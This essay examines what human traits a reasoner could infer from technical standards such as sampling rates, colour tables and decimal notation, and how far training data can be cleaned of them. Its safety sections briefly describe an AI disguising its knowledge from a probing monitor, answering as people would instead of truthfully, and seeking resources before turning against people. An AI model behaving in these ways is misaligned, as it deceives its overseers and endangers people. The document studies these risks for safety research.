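The assumption of good design can also be circular. A reasoner cannot tell whether 44,100 samples per second is a good choice for music without knowing what the listeners can hear. The highest frequency this rate can represent is about 10 per cent above a hearing limit of 20,000 hertz, but 84 per cent above a limit of 12,000 hertz, which some birds have. The reasoner therefore has to decide whether the engineers could hear high notes and left a small margin, or could not and left a large one.

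### Only one species has written standards

Comparing many species that write standards would settle such questions, but the reasoner has data from only one. Biologists have a similar problem with evolution. *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology* concludes that only data on extraterrestrial life can show how far evolution depends on accidents, and *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* reports that nobody has found any so far. Biologists can at least compare millions of species on Earth, but only humans have a number system or a colour standard.

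Archaeology offers a partial comparison, and NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015) devotes several chapters to it. In *Universal Translator Might be Needed to Understand ET*, the archaeologist Paul Wason points out that researchers who study prehistory also work mainly from material traces, without living informants or texts they can read. But they know that the people who made a stone axe had human hands, whereas the reasoner has to work out whether the makers had hands at all and, if so, what kind.

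Having only one species is a more serious problem for some traits than for others. To infer hearing from a sampling rate, the reasoner needs only these particular makers' usual margins, and telephones are not the only machines that show them. Engineers who study vibration commonly take 2.56 samples per second for each hertz of the highest frequency they want to analyse. If the designers of the CD had used the same ratio, the limit they had in mind would have been:

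44,100/2.56 ≈ 17,200 hertz

This is close to the measured human limit of 17,600 hertz at a moderate volume, but the agreement is partly luck, because the exact rate came from television equipment. Technical data contains thousands of cases where the same makers fitted a standard to a known limit, so the reasoner could check how consistent their margins were.

It could not check the link between fingers and number bases this way, because people have almost always had ten fingers. It would need a theory of why any species counts in tens to estimate how often other species would.

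Artefacts can therefore reveal contingent traits that theory alone could not have predicted, but we still need theory to infer those traits. The inference is most reliable when a standard contains direct measurements or when the makers have solved the same design problem many times.

### Which traits a reasoner could recover

The grades below are for a reasoner that knows physics and has software, many files, and the tables from the specifications with their physical units, but has no descriptions of people or other animals.

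| Area | Trait | Grade | Best estimate and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Width of fingertips | Range | Not much over 19 mm, from the spacing of keys |
| Body | Opening of the eye | Range | At least about 1 mm in dim light, from PQ and the candela |
| Body | Number of hands | Suggested only | Two, from the Shift keys and mirrored typing errors |
| Body | Number of fingers | Suggested only | Ten, from decimal notation |
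| Body | Number of teeth | Not recoverable | None |
| Senses | Types of daylight colour receptor | Number | Three, from the colour-matching tables |
| Senses | Frequency of keenest hearing | Number | About 3,300 Hz, from MP3's example models |
| Senses | Highest audible frequency | Range | About 17,000 to 21,000 Hz, from sampling rates |
| Senses | Finest visible detail | Range | Depends on the viewing distance assumed for JPEG |
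| Senses | What a colour looks like | Not recoverable | None |
| History | Number base | Number | Ten, from round values |
| History | An earlier alphabetical keyboard | Suggested only | Seven letters still in order on QWERTY's middle row |
| History | Digital sound stored as television pictures | Suggested only | The rates 44,100 and 44,056 |
| History | Sholes's reasons for placing each letter | Not recoverable | Several explanations fit the layout |
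| Psychology | Preference for round readings | Number | Three to six times the normal frequency at one rainfall station |
| Psychology | Reluctance to relearn a skill | Suggested only | Old layouts on new machines |
| Psychology | Motives, emotions and values | Not recoverable | Many kinds of mind fit the same files |

The grades depend on the evidence available. The number of receptor types would be only a suggestion without the colour-matching tables. A zoology textbook could move the number of fingers up to the first grade, and might even make it possible to work out the number of teeth, since Old World monkeys and apes normally have 32, as people do.

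The psychological traits the reasoner could recover are mostly habits that leave a mark in data, such as rounding. The reasoner might also infer from two incompatible television systems and several national keyboards that the makers lived in groups that did not always coordinate. But many intelligent species might round their measurements, dislike relearning skills and disagree about standards, so these traits would do little to distinguish human minds from others.

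The range of possible minds may be very wide. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* notes that behaviour leaves only limited, indirect fossil evidence, and quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's conjecture that many workable minds would have traits far outside the range that evolved on Earth. If Kelly is right, Nick's doubts about the falling rock also apply to technical standards. Even in Yudkowsky's story, people begin to work out the aliens' psychology only after millennia of receiving pictures of the aliens themselves.

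## Whether the human traces can be removed from technical data

Developers who wanted to hide such traits from a domain-restricted AI would have to clean its training data. They could convert numbers, pictures and sounds to formats less shaped by the human body, or delete the files that reveal too much. Conversion leaves many traces in place, because they come from decisions people made before storing the data.

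### Cleaning the record of a thunderstorm

Imagine a small record of a thunderstorm. An observer read a rain gauge every ten minutes for two hours and wrote down the total in hundredths of an inch. A JPEG photograph shows the gauge in a flat field under the clouds, and an MP3 file contains the thunder. A training set might include thousands of records like this.

The obvious first change is to replace the decimals with binary values. Rounded to the nearest 1/128 inch, a reading of 0.83 becomes 106/128. But each inch has 128 possible values and only 100 hundredths, so 28 values would never appear in any record. Rounding to the nearest 1/64 inch would use every value, but 36 of them would each correspond to two of the original values and the other 28 to only one, so some amounts would be about twice as common as their neighbours. A reasoner could infer from either pattern that the readings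 were originally in hundredths of an inch.

Random noise hides the pattern better. If software adds a random amount between −0.025 and 0.025 inch to every reading, the hundredths digit becomes almost random, and any preference for multiples of 0.05 nearly disappears. But the typical error of a careful reading rises from about 0.003 to 0.015 inch. Noise also can't restore a light shower that the observer recorded as zero.

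An electronic gauge that weighs the water and reports a binary count would avoid the observer's rounding, but only for future storms, so developers would have to give up the existing archives. If the gauge overflowed at 12 inches and ignored anything below a thousandth of an inch, a reasoner could still infer from that range and precision roughly which amounts of rain mattered to its makers.

The photograph needs replacing too, because infinitely many spectra would produce the same three numbers in a pixel. A camera that measured light every 5 nm from 400 to 700 nm would record 61 numbers per pixel. At 16 bits each, a picture of a million pixels would take up 122 megabytes, about 40 times as much as uncompressed RGB. Each narrow band would receive much less light than an ordinary colour filter lets through, so the exposure would be longer and the moving clouds would blur. The new picture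 would have no RGB channels and no sRGB curve, but it would still cover only the range of human sight. If the range were extended to about 1,100 nm, where silicon sensors stop responding, the picture would be better evidence of how silicon responds to light than of how eyes do.

The picture would still show how high the photographer held the camera. On flat ground, the horizon in a level photograph crosses upright objects at the height of the camera. Suppose the gauge is 60 cm tall and covers 120 pixels from bottom to top, and the horizon is 320 pixels above its base. The height of the camera was then:

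60 × 320/120 = 160 cm

This height is about eye level for a standing adult. Mounting cameras at random heights would easily hide this human trace, but the developers would have to think of doing it.

Saving the MP3 file in an uncompressed format would not help, because a decoder cannot restore what the encoder discarded. The new file would be about ten times larger, and its noise would still follow MP3's model of hearing. Converting the old photograph would fail for the same reason. In the decoding contest, JPEG's blocks remained detectable after conversion, shrinking and added noise.

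A fresh recording could use one microphone and 262,144 samples per second, a power of two unrelated to video recorders. At 24 bits per sample, it would take up 47 megabytes a minute, compared with just under 1 for the MP3. This would remove the hearing model, the CD sampling rate and the stereo channels, which suggest a listener with two ears. But manufacturers design most studio microphones for roughly 20 to 20,000 Hz, so an ordinary one would put the limits of human hearing back into the file.

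Converting the table to units based on physical constants would leave it almost as useful, but it can make the remaining human traces easier to interpret. The table could replace inches with the distance that light travels during one cycle of the caesium radiation that defines the second, about 3.26 cm. A hundredth of an inch then becomes 0.0078 units. The readings are still multiples of one small step, and the reasoner now knows how long that step is, which it couldn't learn from an unexplained column of inches. The time between readings has the same problem, since a reasoner that knew the length of the makers' day could work out that exactly 144 intervals fit into it. Dividing every reading by the largest one would remove the physical scale again, but then the table would no longer show how much rain had fallen.

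Even after these changes, the data would still reflect someone's choices about what to record. Somebody thought a storm was worth recording, measured the rainfall but not the radio waves from the lightning, and stopped after two hours. Instruments that switched on at random times and places would hide these choices, but most of their recordings would be of little use for studying storms.

### Christiano's objection

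Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that hiding information about people is probably a poor way to make AI safe. He was considering AI systems trained to answer questions, which might learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the true one. A system that had no information about people could not do this, but Christiano thought some leakage was inevitable, because human artefacts contain clues to how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Those clues would help a system imitate human answers and might not help it answer truthfully, so training could still favour imitation. The training questions and answers also leak information, because they show how people describe the world. Christiano allowed that moderate leakage might be harmless, though it would make him uncomfortable.

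The thunderstorm record supports his more general worry about hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. Developers can remove only the traces they have thought of, and a more capable reasoner might notice one they missed, such as the height of the camera.

One reply is that partial ignorance may still be useful, since an AI that knows how many fingers people have may still not know how to persuade them. This reply is good for number bases, colour channels and sampling rates, but weaker for the choice of subject, which is harder to remove. The choice of subject is also closer to Christiano's worry, because it shows what people pay attention to and how they divide up the world. Cleaning would therefore mostly remove the less dangerous traces. Even so, a list of things people measure only slightly helps someone who wants to deceive them.

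Checking whether an AI had remained ignorant of people would also be difficult. Developers could train a second model to extract facts about people from the first model's internal values, and penalise the first model whenever the second succeeded. But if the second model already knew the facts, its correct answers would not show that the first model knew them. If the second model had little time or computing power to learn the facts, the first might disguise what it knew. The experiment with invented makers would avoid part of this difficulty, because researchers could vary the facts.

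### Garrabrant and Shah on avoiding human models

Also in 2021, Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*, discussed the subject with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Garrabrant's main argument was now about oversight. He thought inspectors might learn to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope that they could tell whether it was modelling people for legitimate reasons or to manipulate them. A ban on all human modelling would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

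Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He also argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, so a physics system could learn from human feedback without learning much about the people who gave it. During the discussion he accepted that if people judge how a system reached its result, and not just the result, their judgements contain much more information about the people making them. He guessed that this might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but add only about 1 per cent to that in a marketing system.

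Avoiding that feedback also has risks. A system that learns only from results has to discover how to reason through a process like evolution, and people may not understand the methods it finds. Shah thought a science-only system would be safer if it were somewhat more capable than people, but much more frightening if vastly more capable. It might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, quickly learn about people and then turn against them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever, but he was unsure which approach was riskier and wanted researchers to pursue both. Shah would not have put resources into avoiding human models. He thought the main alternative, which relies on human oversight, was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

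Garrabrant's argument allows some human traces in the data, but it requires inspectors who can tell when an AI starts to reason about people. He suspected that inspectors might be able to do little more than check whether a model contained information about what people do. Technical standards would make that check almost useless. The base-ten digits inside language models are information about a human choice, so even a model that had learned only decimal arithmetic would fail it.

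### What filtering has achieved

Filtering text by subject works well for removing knowledge found in a small share of documents. *Deep Ignorance* tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Removing 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training left the models with little knowledge of biological threats and no measured loss of unrelated ability. They resisted relearning the subject through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. But they could still use such knowledge when the prompt contained it. A domain-restricted AI might likewise learn about people from a user's descriptions of them.

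Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98 per cent of the unwanted material, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a study of filtering for quality, found that large models with enough computing power do best with no filter, because they can extract useful information even from very noisy data. Deleting data could therefore make such models worse, and the finding also suggests that they would make good use of any clues left behind.

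A language model can learn about a subject from even a few fragments. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Their own filter worked better as models grew, but they warn that much more capable models might learn a filtered subject from the few samples that get through.

The test closest to technical data used proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed all proteins labelled as viral from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. They measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the score rose by 0.196 with the full data and by 0.071 with the filtered data. The filtered models therefore made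 about 36 per cent of the normal gain without training on the removed proteins, though the uncertainty is wide (13 to 60 per cent). Non-viral proteins that resembled viral ones remained in the data and may have helped. Further training on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for about 80 dollars or less.

### Models that stop at a historical date

Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a chosen year, partly to see what someone could have foreseen at the time. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with a cutoff at the end of 1930. The researchers used a classifier to remove documents with anachronisms, but the model still had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

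In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked several such models about events before and after their cutoffs. The table shows how often each model gave at least some correct information that was not in the question.

| Model | Last year of text | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
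| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The low figures in the last column partly reflect weak models. TimeCapsuleLLM revealed no later events, but it could reproduce hardly any earlier ones either. The two models that reproduced the most earlier events also leaked the most later ones. Luo and colleagues traced one leak in their own model, TypewriterLM, to a technical series, *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The library catalogue dated the series by its first volume, from 1882, so a later volume that mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 passed the filter.

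Old Chinese books are harder to date. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a first attempt that assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The program matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu then rebuilt the collection and searched it for later text, using signs that the cleaning rules had not relied on. The search found late prefaces, at least four books that seemed to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. The tests on the finished model detected none of this material.

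Twentieth-century editors added modern punctuation to every book in Liu's collection, and the characters follow modern conventions. The cutoff therefore applies only to the wording. This is the nearest precedent for technical data, where a filter could remove every sentence about people but leave the format of the numbers unchanged.

Using AI to clean the data could add new traces. Levine and colleagues found that modern transcription systems sometimes insert modern facts into old texts. Traits can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes experiments in which one model acquired a trait by training on filtered sequences of numbers that another had written. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports a similar effect with paraphrased text, though it was strong for only two of five traits. With numbers,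 most attempts to pass traits between different kinds of model failed, so these experiments do not show that a person's traits could reach a model this way. They are still a reason for developers to be careful about replacing human records with data written by a model that has learned about people.

### Traces in a few tables and traces in every file

Filtering should also work on measured tables, such as the colour-matching functions and MP3's hearing thresholds, because they are precise and appear in relatively few documents. An AI trained without them would be less useful for designing screens or audio software. Developers would also have to look for hints in related material, such as the brightness weights in television software, which come from the same colour measurements. *Connecting the Dots* showed that models can combine scattered evidence to identify a hidden city.

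Developers cannot filter out decimal notation or three-channel pictures in the same way. They can accept losing 8 per cent of their documents, but deleting every file with a decimal number or a colour picture would leave very little. The low leakage rates of the historical models are no guide here either, because a later event may have appeared in only a few stray documents in those models' training data, whereas decimal numbers appear throughout technical data. It helps the developers that these widespread traces are mostly weak evidence about bodies.

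JPEG is an exception, because many ordinary picture files contain a table of rounding steps based on measurements of human sight. Developers could recompress all those pictures with equal steps for every pattern, but the original steps would often leave detectable traces in the new files.
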